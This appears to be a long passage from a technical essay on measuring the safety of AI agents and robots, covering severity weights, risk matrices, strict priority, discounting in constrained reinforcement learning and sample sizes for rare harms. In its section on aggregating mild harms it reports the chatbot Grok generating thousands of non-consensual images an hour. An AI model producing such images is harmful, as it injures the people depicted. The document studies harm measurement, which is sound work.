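Let N_k be the number of events at level k in one mission, so that the frequency per mission is f_k = E[N_k]. If each event at level k costs w_k, the total safety cost of a mission is

Z = w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ + … + w_K N_K

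The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

E[Z] = w₁E[N₁] + … + w_K E[N_K] = w₁f₁ + … + w_K f_K = W

When the severity weights equal the costs, the severity-weighted harm frequency per mission equals the expected cost per mission, even if events cluster in the same missions. With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, the three policies in the running example have weighted totals of 80,000, 40,000 and 50,000 per 100,000 missions. Dividing by 100,000 gives their expected costs per mission of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5.

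The proof assumes that later harm counts as much as earlier harm and that every event at a given severity level does the same damage. If damage varies within a level, the weight has to be the average damage at that level, and this average may differ between agents. For example, if two robots each cause ten serious injuries, but one breaks wrists and the other breaks hips, using the same weight for both will miss the difference in damage.

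Expected cost and the severity profile differ in what people report and who chooses the weights. A designer usually fixes the costs before the agent plans. If the designer publishes only a total cost of 40,000, readers can't tell whether it came from 400 serious events or four catastrophes. If an assessor publishes the severity profile, a regulator, an insurer and a neighbour can each apply their own weights without repeating the tests.

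A designer who sets a separate budget for each severity level also sets weights between the levels without seeing them, and these weights change with the rewards available. In the earlier delivery example, the budgets were 0.1 minor events and 0.005 serious events per mission. The robot's three routes have equal value when the penalty is 10 points for a minor event and 200 for a serious one, so these budgets imply that a serious event is 20 times as bad as a minor one. The designer's own cost scale put the ratio at 100. If the shortcut earned 14 points instead of 10, the same budgets would imply a ratio of 40.

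### Weights that reverse the ranking

Three sets of weights, each of which makes severe harm count for more than mild harm, put the policies in three different orders. The totals are per 100,000 missions:

| Weights (minor : serious : catastrophic) | A | B | C | Safest to least safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 10 : 100 | 80,000 | 4,000 | 500 | C, B, A |
| 1 : 100 : 10,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | B, C, A |
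| 1 : 1,000 : 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 400,000 | 5,000,000 | A, B, C |

Policy A is safer than B if a serious event counts for more than 200 minor ones, and safer than C if a catastrophe counts for more than 16,000 minor ones. B is safer than C if a catastrophe counts for more than 80 serious events. Different weights can produce all six possible orders. Weights of 1 : 1,000 : 10,000, for example, give C, A, B, from safest to least safe. An assessor who wanted a particular policy to rank first could therefore find plausible-looking weights that put it there.

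Weights matter much less when the exceedance curves do not cross. If G_k is the frequency of harm at level k or above, the weighted total can also be written as

W = w₁G₁ + (w₂ − w₁)G₂ + … + (w_K − w_{K−1})G_K

Each event contributes the first weight, plus the increase in weight at every further level it reaches. If the weights rise with severity, none of these increases is negative, so an agent with a lower curve at every level has a lower total whatever the exact weights. The earlier comparison of Waymo's injury crashes with those of human drivers is an example of this.

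### Where weights come from

Governments often derive severity weights from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used a figure of about this size in recent years, and values injuries as fractions of it: 0.3% for a minor injury and 10.5% for a serious one. Minor injuries, serious injuries and deaths therefore have weights of roughly 1:35:333. The amount people would pay depends on their income and on how well they understand small probabilities.

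British railways have long used a scale called fatalities and weighted injuries, which needs no prices. A major injury counts as a tenth of a death, a minor injury that the operator must report as a two-hundredth, and the slightest injuries as a thousandth. Suppose that the minor events in the running example are reportable injuries, the serious events are major injuries and each catastrophe is a single death. On the railway scale, the harm over 100,000 missions is equivalent to 400 deaths for policy A, 40 for B and 5 for C. The American fractions rank the policies in the same order. Switching from A to C looks sensible if the minor events are 80,000 injuries, though it seemed absurd when they were scuffed walls. Neither scale can value the damage to walls, because both cover only harm to people.

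Researchers without such a scale often choose weights by judgement. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 to four levels of incident severity. They loosely modelled the scale on the KABCO injury grades but did not derive the numbers from data.

A different approach is to choose weights that give a stable ranking. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested medical advice from AI systems on 100 cases adapted from real consultations between doctors, with ten variants of each. Three doctors rated every plausible action in each case, and a system made an error if it recommended something harmful or left out something necessary. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. To choose these weights, Wu and colleagues searched a grid of possible values and compared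 the ranking of systems at each point with the rankings at neighbouring points. They took the lowest weights at which the rank correlation reached 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings.

This protects the ranking from small changes in the weights, but it does not show that a severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. In the running example, the weights 1 : 10 : 100 and 1 : 1,000 : 1,000,000 rank the policies in exactly opposite orders, and neither order changes if we halve or double any one weight. A search for stability would rule out 1 : 100 : 10,000, since doubling the weight of a catastrophe moves policy C from second place to last, but it would give no reason to prefer either of the other two sets.

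The NOHARM weights are used in a score that combines how much of a system's advice is appropriate with how much of the necessary advice it gives. This score is not a harm frequency. Wu and colleagues report the frequency of potentially severe harm separately, and it ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing had a rate of 37%, because the benchmark counts harm from missing advice as well as from harmful recommendations.

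The rule for assigning events to severity levels can matter as much as the weights. In NOHARM, an error counts as severe only if all three doctors rate it severe. If one of them disagrees, the error counts as moderate and its weight falls from 24 to 8.

### Ranks and risk matrices

Severity levels often have numbers such as 1, 2 and 3, but these only give the order of the levels, which would be the same if the labels were 1, 5 and 70. An assessor who uses 1, 2 and 3 as weights is claiming that a catastrophe is only three times as bad as a minor event. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) avoids this mistake with AI incidents rated from 1 to 5. It treats the ratings as ordered groups and calculates with the number of incidents in each group.

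The average severity rank can also fall when an agent does more harm. If an agent's only harmful event is a catastrophe, its average rank is 3. If it also causes nine minor events, the average falls to 1.2.

Many organisations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or score. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. Suppose the bands divide at a probability of 1% and a cost of 100. A hazard below both lines is green, a hazard above one is amber, and a hazard above both is red. A hazard with a probability of 0.9% and a cost of 90 is green, with an expected cost of 0.81. A hazard with a probability of 2% and a cost of 10 is amber, but its expected cost is 0.2. An organisation that dealt with amber hazards first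 would start with the second hazard, although its expected cost is about a quarter of the first's.

Many matrices multiply the severity and probability ranks, which can make the comparison worse. Suppose the probability rank is 1 for harm in fewer than 0.1% of missions, 2 for harm in 0.1% to 10%, and 3 for harm in more than 10%. Policy A then scores 3 × 1 = 3, policy B scores 2 × 2 = 4 and policy C scores 1 × 3 = 3. B looks the most dangerous, although it has the lowest expected cost of the three on the original cost scale. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than a random choice when the more frequent hazards are also the milder ones. That pattern is common in safety work, and the three policies follow it.

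Risk matrices are reasonable for quick screening when nobody has good numbers, if someone rechecks the hazards they rate low. Cox judges matrices against expected cost, a standard some people reject. Rejecting it does little to defend matrices, because their bands and scores also trade frequency against severity, only less visibly than a set of weights does.

### Strict priority for the gravest harm

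Strict priority is a consistent rule for anyone who rejects every finite weight for a death. It ranks agents by their frequency of catastrophes, breaks ties by the frequency of serious events, and breaks any remaining ties by the frequency of minor events. Policies A and B never cause catastrophes, and A causes no serious events either, so the order is A, B, C.

Weighting approaches this rule as each level's weight grows relative to that of the level below. For any two agents with known frequencies, a large enough finite weight gives the same answer as the rule. When comparing A with C, any weight above 16,000 for a catastrophe is enough. But no single weight is large enough for every pair. If policy C caused a catastrophe in only one mission in a billion, the weight would have to exceed 800 million to rank A ahead of C.

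Under strict priority, even a tiny change in the frequency of catastrophes outweighs any change at the lower levels. Suppose a software update would prevent all 400 of policy B's serious events per 100,000 missions but add one catastrophe per trillion missions. Strict priority rules out the update, so hundreds of people suffer broken bones to avoid a catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen. Two real agents also almost never have exactly the same frequency of catastrophes, so that frequency alone would almost always decide the ranking, even when the difference is too small to measure.

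The continuity axiom of expected utility theory rules out strict priority. If a scuffed wall is worse than no harm but better than a death, the axiom requires that some chance of death be exactly as bad as the certainty of a scuffed wall. A supporter of strict priority has to deny that any such chance exists, which may be acceptable for scuffed walls but is much harder to accept for broken bones.

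Many mild harms can also add up to a severe one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Each image might rate a severity of 2 or 3 on its own, but the paper rates the millions of images together at 4 to 5. It criticises existing frameworks for assessing incidents one at a time. A weighted sum grows with every image, but under strict priority no number of images could outweigh a single event at a higher level unless someone reclassified the images as one incident.

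### A planner that combines weights with a limit

A compromise is to give grave risks priority only above a limit and use weights below it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner for self-driving cars that does this. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user as the probability of a collision times the estimated harm. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) describes other vehicle planners that define risk as the same product.

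Geisslinger and colleagues' planner measures harm as the probability, from 0 to 1, that a collision causes a serious or worse injury. A statistical model of American crash records estimates this probability from the vehicles' masses, speeds and angle of impact, and property damage does not count. They deliberately avoid deciding whether a death is worse than a lifelong injury. In effect, the planner gives every serious injury or death a weight of 1 and everything milder a weight of 0, so multiplying the probability of a collision by its harm gives the probability of a serious or worse injury.

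Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying probability by harm can give likely mild harm and unlikely grave harm the same risk. A 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.01 and a 0.1% chance of one with a harm of 1 both have a risk of 0.001. Their planner therefore adds a penalty based on the worst harm any road user could suffer, however unlikely. Another penalty applies when a path puts much more risk on some people than on others. The planner also gives less weight, though never zero, to the risk to a road user who is responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. The designer chooses how much each of these considerations counts.

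A planner with a maximum acceptable risk may choose a path above that limit only when no path meets its requirements. A car stuck behind cyclists must stay there if overtaking would exceed the limit, however much time it would save. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner chooses by risk alone. Below the limit, it can accept a tiny increase in risk for a smoother or faster journey, which strict priority would forbid. The drawback is a sharp boundary, where the planner must choose a path just under the limit instead of one just above it, even if the safer path is far slower.

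### Weighted violations by software agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply severity weights to agents that use software tools. They tested 15 language models on two benchmarks. One of these simulates airline customer service, and a language model judged whether the agents broke rules such as checking a customer's identity or charging the correct amount. Low, medium and high severity violations have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts. The safety score is

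1 − P(violation) × E[weight | violation]

The part after the minus sign is a severity-weighted harm frequency with one event per task. Rabanser and colleagues also report its two factors separately: the share of tasks with a violation and the average weight of those violations. The average weight is misleading on its own. Suppose an agent commits high-severity violations in 2% of tasks and no others, so the average weight is 1. If it also starts committing low-severity violations in another 8% of tasks, the average weight falls to 0.4, even though the agent has become less safe. The full safety score correctly falls from 0.98 to 0.96.

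The newest models broke rules less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 tasks from the airline benchmark because others contained errors, and they ran each task five times. These are too few runs to show much about rare severe violations, and the judge may also have made mistakes.

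They keep safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, because including it would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. If safety were a fourth equal part of the score, a fall of 0.01 in safety would lower the total by only 0.0025, and a small gain in consistency could make up for it. They recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

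The same argument applies within the safety score. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks and an agent with low-severity violations in 4% both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues credit the product of probability and severity to Kaplan and Garrick, who objected to reducing risk to that product. An operator who wants a hard constraint would do better to place it on the frequency of high-severity violations.

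### Counts and weighted counts of incidents

Weights can also change an apparent trend. Abraham and colleagues applied their weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 to 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports. The monthly number of incidents had a flat trend (p = 0.775), while the severity-weighted total rose slightly (p = 0.078). Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious but not more frequent.

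The evidence for this is weak. Neither trend is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a different regression in the same paper shows a significant rise in the number of incidents. Neither series accounts for miles driven. Abraham and colleagues also calculated incidents per mile in California for the four years with mileage data, and that rate fell, but not significantly.

The severity ratings are a bigger problem. The database rates 72 of the 75 incidents as negligible or minor, three as substantial and none as severe, although the incidents include a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The ratings come from a field that records national security impact, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge is a poor guide to physical harm. With their weights, the 75 incidents total 180. If the two fatal crashes were rated severe, the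 highest weight, they alone would contribute 100. Both happened in the first half of the period, so this change would pull the weighted trend downwards and might reverse it.

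## How discounting over time changes each measure

The severity-weighted harm frequency equals the expected cost only if later harm counts as much as earlier harm. In many planners it counts for less. They multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The discounted cost of a policy is then

E[γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … + γ^T c(s_T, a_T)]

At γ = 0.99, harm at step 69 counts for half its full cost and harm at step 100 for 37%. Some authors number the steps from 0 instead of 1, so that the first step counts in full. This numbering divides every total by γ and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

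If an agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever, and the first step counts in full, its discounted cost is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). This number is called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. Steps beyond the horizon still count, and at γ = 0.99 they carry 37% of the total weight. How much time the horizon covers depends on how long a step lasts. A horizon of 100 steps is ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and 100 minutes for one that acts once a minute.

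### Three readings of the discount factor

Many designers discount because it makes planning and learning easier. A planner usually starts with rough estimates of the future cost from each state and improves them by repeatedly recalculating each one from the estimates for the states that may follow. When γ is below 1, each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the estimates converge to a single answer. Chow and colleagues note that with a discount factor below 1, they would also not need to limit the length of a run. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that learning with neural networks is generally more stable at a lower γ, even when the task itself involves no discounting. A γ chosen for these reasons is a setting of the algorithm and doesn't measure how bad later harm is.

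The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability, before each step, that the agent continues rather than stopping for good. The agent then reaches step t with probability γ^t, so a cost planned for step t adds γ^t times that cost to the average. The discounted sum is therefore the ordinary expected cost of missions that end at random. This interpretation holds only if stopping is harmless and unrelated to the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a drone that stops because it has crashed.

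Finally, γ may express a judgement that later harm matters less. The discounted sum is then an average of how much the harm matters to whoever made that judgement, rather than of how much harm people suffer. It is an ordinary expectation over real missions only when γ is the chance that the mission continues. Missions in the running example always last 100 steps, so discounting there needs one of the other two justifications.

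### A reversed ranking and a growing budget

With γ = 0.99, the expected costs in the running example change as follows:

| Policy | When harm happens | Expected cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | steps 1 to 4 | 0.8 | 0.780 |
| B | step 10 | 0.4 | 0.362 |
| C | step 100 | 0.5 | 0.183 |

Policy C now ranks as safer than policy B, although discounting has not prevented any catastrophes. With a budget of 0.2, C would be the only acceptable policy. The ranking reverses whenever γ is below about 0.9975, so even mild discounting can cause it. That threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of about 400 steps, four times the length of a mission.

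Discounting has the same effect here as a change in the severity weights. A catastrophe at step 100 counts as 3,660 instead of 10,000, and a serious event at step 10 counts as about 90 instead of 100. One catastrophe under policy C therefore counts as much as about 40 of policy B's serious events, instead of 100 on the published cost scale.

A planner that minimises discounted cost also has an incentive to postpone harm. If a delivery robot can cross a dangerous road at any point in its mission, delaying the crossing by 69 steps halves the discounted cost of the risk at a discount factor of 0.99 per step, even though the people on the road are in just as much danger.

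Discounting also loosens a limit on the total cost of each run, as a recursion in the survey by Wachi and colleagues shows. Let ξ be the limit on the discounted total, and number the steps from 0. Before step h, the agent has used up part of ξ, and a cost at step h will use up only γ^h times its size. The largest cost that the agent can afford at that step is therefore

η_h = (ξ − c₀ − γc₁ − … − γ^(h−1) c_(h−1)) / γ^h

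To find the next value, we subtract γ^h c_h from the bracket and divide by γ^(h+1) instead of γ^h, which gives

η_(h+1) = (η_h − c_h) / γ, with η₀ = ξ

The agent stays within the total limit exactly when the cost at every step h is at most η_h. Each harmless step divides the unspent budget by γ, so at γ = 0.99 the budget grows by about 1% a step. A budget of 1 grows to 2.73 after 100 harmless steps, and after 917 it exceeds 10,000, the cost of a catastrophe in the running example. An agent whose budget allowed only one minor event at the start of a long run could then cause a catastrophe and still stay within the limit.

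The algorithm in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids this growth by tracking the undiscounted budget. At each step it subtracts the costs so far, spreads what is left evenly over the remaining steps, and uses the discounted total of that spread as the limit. With a budget of 1 and a 100-step mission, the discounted limit is 0.63 at the start, 0.79 after 50 harmless steps and 1 at the last step.

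### The probability of harm

A chance constraint limits the probability that harm occurs by some step T, which is P(τ ≤ T) if τ is the step at which harm first occurs. The discounted counterpart is E[γ^τ], which counts a run as γ^τ if harm occurs and as 0 if it never does. If the agent continues with probability γ before each step, E[γ^τ] is the probability that harm occurs before the agent stops. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) proves the equivalent result for staying safe, that its discounted safety value is exactly the probability that no violation occurs before a randomly timed end.

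Suppose the risk of harm is 0.001 at every step until harm occurs. The probability that it first occurs at step t is 0.999^(t−1) × 0.001. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all steps gives

E[γ^τ] = 0.001γ / (1 − 0.999γ)

If each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of harm, the discounted probability of harm at γ = 0.99 is 0.00099/0.01099, or 0.090. The undiscounted probability is 9.5% by step 100, 63% by step 1,000 and over 99.99% by step 10,000. Over an infinite horizon it is 100%.

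A designer who limited the discounted value to 0.1 would therefore approve an agent that is certain to cause harm if it runs for long enough. Removing the discount doesn't by itself make the limit useful, because an agent with a one-in-a-billion risk per step is also certain to cause harm over an infinite horizon. When some risk remains at every step, an undiscounted limit needs a finite horizon, such as one mission, or a rate, such as the probability of harm per hour. An infinite horizon works only if the agent can make itself permanently safe, such as by returning to its dock and switching off.

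Discounting can also weaken a limit on the number of unsafe steps in a finite mission. Suppose a designer limits the average discounted number to δ. In a 100-step mission at γ = 0.99, each unsafe step counts for at least 0.366, so the average undiscounted number, and the probability of any violation, can reach δ/0.366, or 2.73δ. Reducing the limit to 0.366δ keeps both at or below δ, but is stricter than necessary about early violations. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that a suitable limit on discounted cost can guarantee a chance constraint without being equivalent to it. Their method can discount the reward and leave the chance constraint undiscounted.

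### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Some robot controllers measure how close the agent comes to danger instead of adding up costs. Let ℓ(x) be a danger score that is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, and let V(x) be the worst score that the robot will reach from state x onwards. If x′ is the next state,

V(x) = max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

A negative V(x) means that the robot will stay safe forever. But this equation can have many solutions. If a robot stays forever in a state with a score of −1, the equation becomes V = max{−1, V}, which is true for −1 and every larger number, so an algorithm that starts from a wrong value may never correct it.

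Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version to solve this problem. *λ-Reachability* (2026) writes it as

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

With discounting, the only solution for the parked robot is −1. More generally, the equation has one solution, which approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. *λ-Reachability* also interprets γ here as the probability that the run continues.

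For any fixed γ below 1, the robot gets less warning. Suppose it is heading for a certain collision from which it can't recover, and the score is 1 in the collision and −1 before it. At k steps from the collision, the equation gives V = 2γ^k − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is positive when the collision is at most 68 steps away and negative when it is further off, so a controller that treats negative values as safe would miss a collision 69 steps away. With γ = 0.999, it would miss one 693 steps away. This may be harmless for a small robot that can brake within ten steps, but a loaded ship might need to turn long before the value becomes positive.

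*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted methods for changing the meaning of the value to make the algorithm converge. It proposes a discounted equation that keeps the original boundary between safe and unsafe states, and its results agreed closely with those of standard methods in numerical tests. Discounting isn't needed for convergence when the planning horizon is limited. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) treats it as optional in that case, though it can still help an algorithm learn by rewarding earlier arrival at the goal.

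Discounting affects measures of success in a similar way. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted value for reaching a safe base, which is higher when the agent arrives sooner. For a given policy, this value is positive in the same states as the undiscounted value. A positive value therefore means that safe arrival is possible, but a low value may mean either that the agent will probably fail or that it will take a long time to arrive.

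### Discounted counts and long-run averages

For an agent that runs without a fixed end, the total number of harmful events may be infinite, so assessors need an average. One option is to discount the events and multiply the total by 1 − γ, as Kushwaha and colleagues do for visits to each state. The weights on the steps then add up to 1, so the result is an average frequency per step that gives more weight to early steps. The other option is the long-run average, which is the number of events in the first T steps divided by T, as T grows without limit. Assessors can calculate either average for each severity level.

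Suppose a robot's brakes wear out after 200 steps, and it then causes a minor event in 1% of steps. Its long-run frequency is 0.01 per step. The discounted frequency is 0.01 × γ²⁰⁰, which is 0.0013 at γ = 0.99, 0.0082 at γ = 0.999 and 0.0098 at γ = 0.9999. In any MDP with finitely many states, a fixed policy's discounted frequency approaches its long-run average as γ approaches 1. The discounted frequency is a good approximation of the average only when the effective horizon is much longer than problems such as worn brakes take to appear.

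An agent may meet a limit on discounted cost and still exceed the corresponding limit on long-run average cost, as *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that discounted costs push learning algorithms towards policies that are safe only in the short term, and it proposes an algorithm that limits the average cost instead. Discounting can still help solve average-cost problems. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) solves a series of discounted problems and carries their guarantees over to the average-cost problem.

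Discounting can also make an agent accept a small cost forever to avoid a larger one that would soon be over. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent starts at one end of a row of six positions, and its goal is at the other end. Staying put costs 1 per step. The five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order, and there are no costs after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted cost is 11.4 for going to the goal and 10 for staying put forever, so the agent stays. With a factor of 0.95, the costs are 13.1 and 20, so it goes. If each unit of cost were an injury, the agent with the factor of 0.9 would accept one injury per step forever to avoid a total of 15.

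Discounting gives less weight to later harm, but the long-run average gives no weight to any finite amount of harm. A robot that causes ten catastrophes in its first week and never harms anyone again has a long-run catastrophe frequency of zero. Operators who use the long-run average therefore need a separate limit on harm during the start-up period. For missions of bounded length, the undiscounted frequency of harm per mission avoids both problems.

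### Separate discount factors for reward and cost

A designer may have a good reason to discount the reward but not the harm. A late parcel is worth less to the customer, but a broken leg is just as bad at the end of a mission as at the beginning. Wachi and colleagues allow for this by giving the reward and the safety cost separate discount factors, γ_r and γ_c.

Planning is simpler when reward and cost have the same discount factor, because the planner can then treat the reward minus λ times the cost as a single reward. When the factors differ, the weight of cost relative to reward changes by a factor of γ_c/γ_r at each step.

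Suppose the delivery robot chooses between the shortcut and the long route at every step. The shortcut earns 4 extra points and adds an expected cost of 2. If λ = 1, γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 1, the extra reward at step t is worth 4 × 0.99^t, while the penalty is always 2. The robot should take the shortcut through step 68 and the long route from then on, even though it faces the same choice each time.

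When the reward and costs have different discount factors, the best policy may depend on the step number or on what has happened so far. Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz studied this problem in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), with every discount factor below 1. They proved that if at least one policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal policy that follows a fixed rule with no randomness from some step onward. Before that step, the policy may change over time and make some choices at random.

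*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) discounts the reward but limits the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It adds a safety level to the state to record the highest probability of harm the agent is still allowed. The agent divides this probability among the possible next states, as McMahan's method divides a cost budget, so it can choose its action from the present state and safety level alone. The limit is guaranteed both during and after training, but the designer must know the probabilities of moving between safe and unsafe states.

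### Training with discounting and testing without it

Researchers often train an agent on discounted costs and then test it on undiscounted ones. Many learning algorithms use a critic, a learned function that predicts the future cost of an action, and the critic usually discounts future costs. Benchmarks add up an episode's costs without discounting. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) acknowledges this difference and converts the episode's cost budget into the critic's discounted units.

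Converting a limit on the frequency of harm into a discounted budget requires an assumption about when harm occurs. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly, so the budget is roughly the frequency limit divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 10% becomes a budget of 0.1/0.01 = 10. In a 1,000-step episode, the 10% limit allows 100 unsafe steps, but the discounted budget allows only ten if they all come at the start. If the agent is safe for the first 230 steps, it can be unsafe for the remaining 770 without exceeding the budget.

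Recent experiments show that agents trained on discounted costs often exceed an undiscounted budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, evaluated five standard algorithms whose critics learned from discounted costs. Each test episode could last up to 1,000 steps and had an undiscounted budget of 25. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, four of the algorithms had average costs between 47 and 55. The fifth averaged 19, within the budget, but it achieved little of the task, and the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139.

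Discounting may have contributed to these results, since at γ = 0.99 a critic gives harm 300 steps ahead only 5% of the weight it gives immediate harm. But Tetteh and Fleming didn't vary the discount factor, and their other results suggest that discounting isn't the whole explanation. On two simulated locomotion tasks, agents with discounted critics performed well while keeping even the average cost of their worst tenth of episodes within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results depend on how often an agent can complete an episode both safely and with a high reward. Some algorithms partly correct for the critic's discounting by adjusting their penalty according to the undiscounted costs of recent episodes. The critic still determines which actions the agent learns to avoid, however.

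*SaFormer* (2023) comes closer to testing the effect of the discount factor. It compares algorithms that learn from recorded data, with and without cost discounting. Without discounting, all the competing algorithms exceeded their cost limits, and two became extremely unstable. The limits also differed between the two settings (400 and 4,300), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discounting either. Still, the results suggest that designers can't always fix the mismatch by setting γ to 1. A better test would train the same algorithm with several cost discount factors, keep everything else the same, and measure undiscounted harm.

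### Whether later harm matters less

Discounting raises an ethical question when governments compare harm today with harm decades away. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that the date of a harm has no moral importance in itself. Even at a modest rate of 3% a year, one death today counts for as much as 19 deaths a century from now, and it's hard to see why the later deaths should count for so little.

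Defenders of discounting often argue that a predicted harm may never happen. Cowen and Parfit reply that this is a reason to discount harms for being unlikely rather than for being late, since some distant harms are much more likely than some immediate ones. In the running example, the probabilities already include all the uncertainty, so a planner that discounts policy C's catastrophes because the future is uncertain counts that uncertainty twice.

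Opportunity cost is a stronger argument for discounting lives. Money that isn't spent on safety today can earn a return and pay for more safety later. *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (Keeler and Cretin, 1983) showed that discounting money but not lives leads to a paradox. Suppose a programme could save 100 lives this year, and its budget would grow by 3% if invested for a year. Waiting would then save 103 lives, and the same reasoning would apply next year, so the programme would never start. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes the reason to wait.

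Cowen and Parfit accept that investment returns matter, but think we should count them directly. If a delay would save three more lives, that is a reason to delay, but it doesn't make a later death less bad. The argument also doesn't apply when nobody invests the money, or when money can't repair the harm. The paradox does show that an agency needs some rule, such as discounting lives or setting a deadline, to stop it from postponing its work forever.

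The UK Treasury takes an intermediate position in the 2022 edition of its *Green Book*, a guide to assessing public spending. Over the first 30 years, it discounts most costs and benefits at 3.5% a year but effects on health and life at only 1.5%. The 2-point difference reflects expected growth in incomes, which makes an extra pound worth less but not an extra year of healthy life. Of the remaining 1.5%, one point is for the risk of a catastrophe that would upset all plans, which is similar to the chance that operation stops, and only half a point is for a preference for the present.

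These rates are far lower than the discount rates in many planners. If a robot takes one step per second, γ = 0.99 halves the weight of an injury every 69 seconds. At the Treasury's rate for health, the weight takes about 47 years to halve. At that rate, harm at the end of a 100-second mission would keep more than 99.9999% of its weight, and policy B would still rank as safer than policy C.

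## Estimating the measures from tests and experience

The running example gives the probability of every harm, but an assessor usually has to estimate these probabilities from test runs, simulations or operating records. The probabilities of rare harms are difficult to estimate because most tests contain few or no instances of them.

### Sample sizes for a 10% error

Suppose a mission causes harm with probability p and that the harm always has the same cost. An assessor runs n independent missions and uses the share with harm as the estimate of p. The standard error, which measures how much this estimate varies from one test to another, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing it by p gives the relative standard error:

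√((1 − p)/(np))

If we set this to 10% and solve for n, we get

n = (1 − p)/(0.01p)

The estimated expected cost is the estimate of p multiplied by the cost of the harm. This multiplies the standard error and the true value by the same factor, so estimating the expected cost requires as many missions as estimating p to the same relative error.

| Policy | Probability of harm | Missions needed | Harmful missions among them |
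|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 400 | 80 |
| B | 0.004 | 24,900 | about 100 |
| C | 0.00005 | about 2 million | about 100 |

When harm is rare, the assessor has to observe about 100 harmful missions. For policy C that means about 100 catastrophes, so the assessor could responsibly run the test only in a simulator.

In a much smaller test of 1,000 missions, policy C will probably look harmless. The probability of no catastrophe is 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 95%, in which case the measured cost is zero. Policy B would cause about four serious events in the same number of missions, so C would usually appear safer. In the other 5% of tests, at least one catastrophe occurs and the measured cost is at least 10 per mission, which is 20 times the true value of 0.5. The estimate is correct on average, but no single test of this size can give a result close to the true value.

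### When a test finds no harm

A test without harm still gives an upper limit on the probability of harm. If that probability is p, the chance of n harmless missions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

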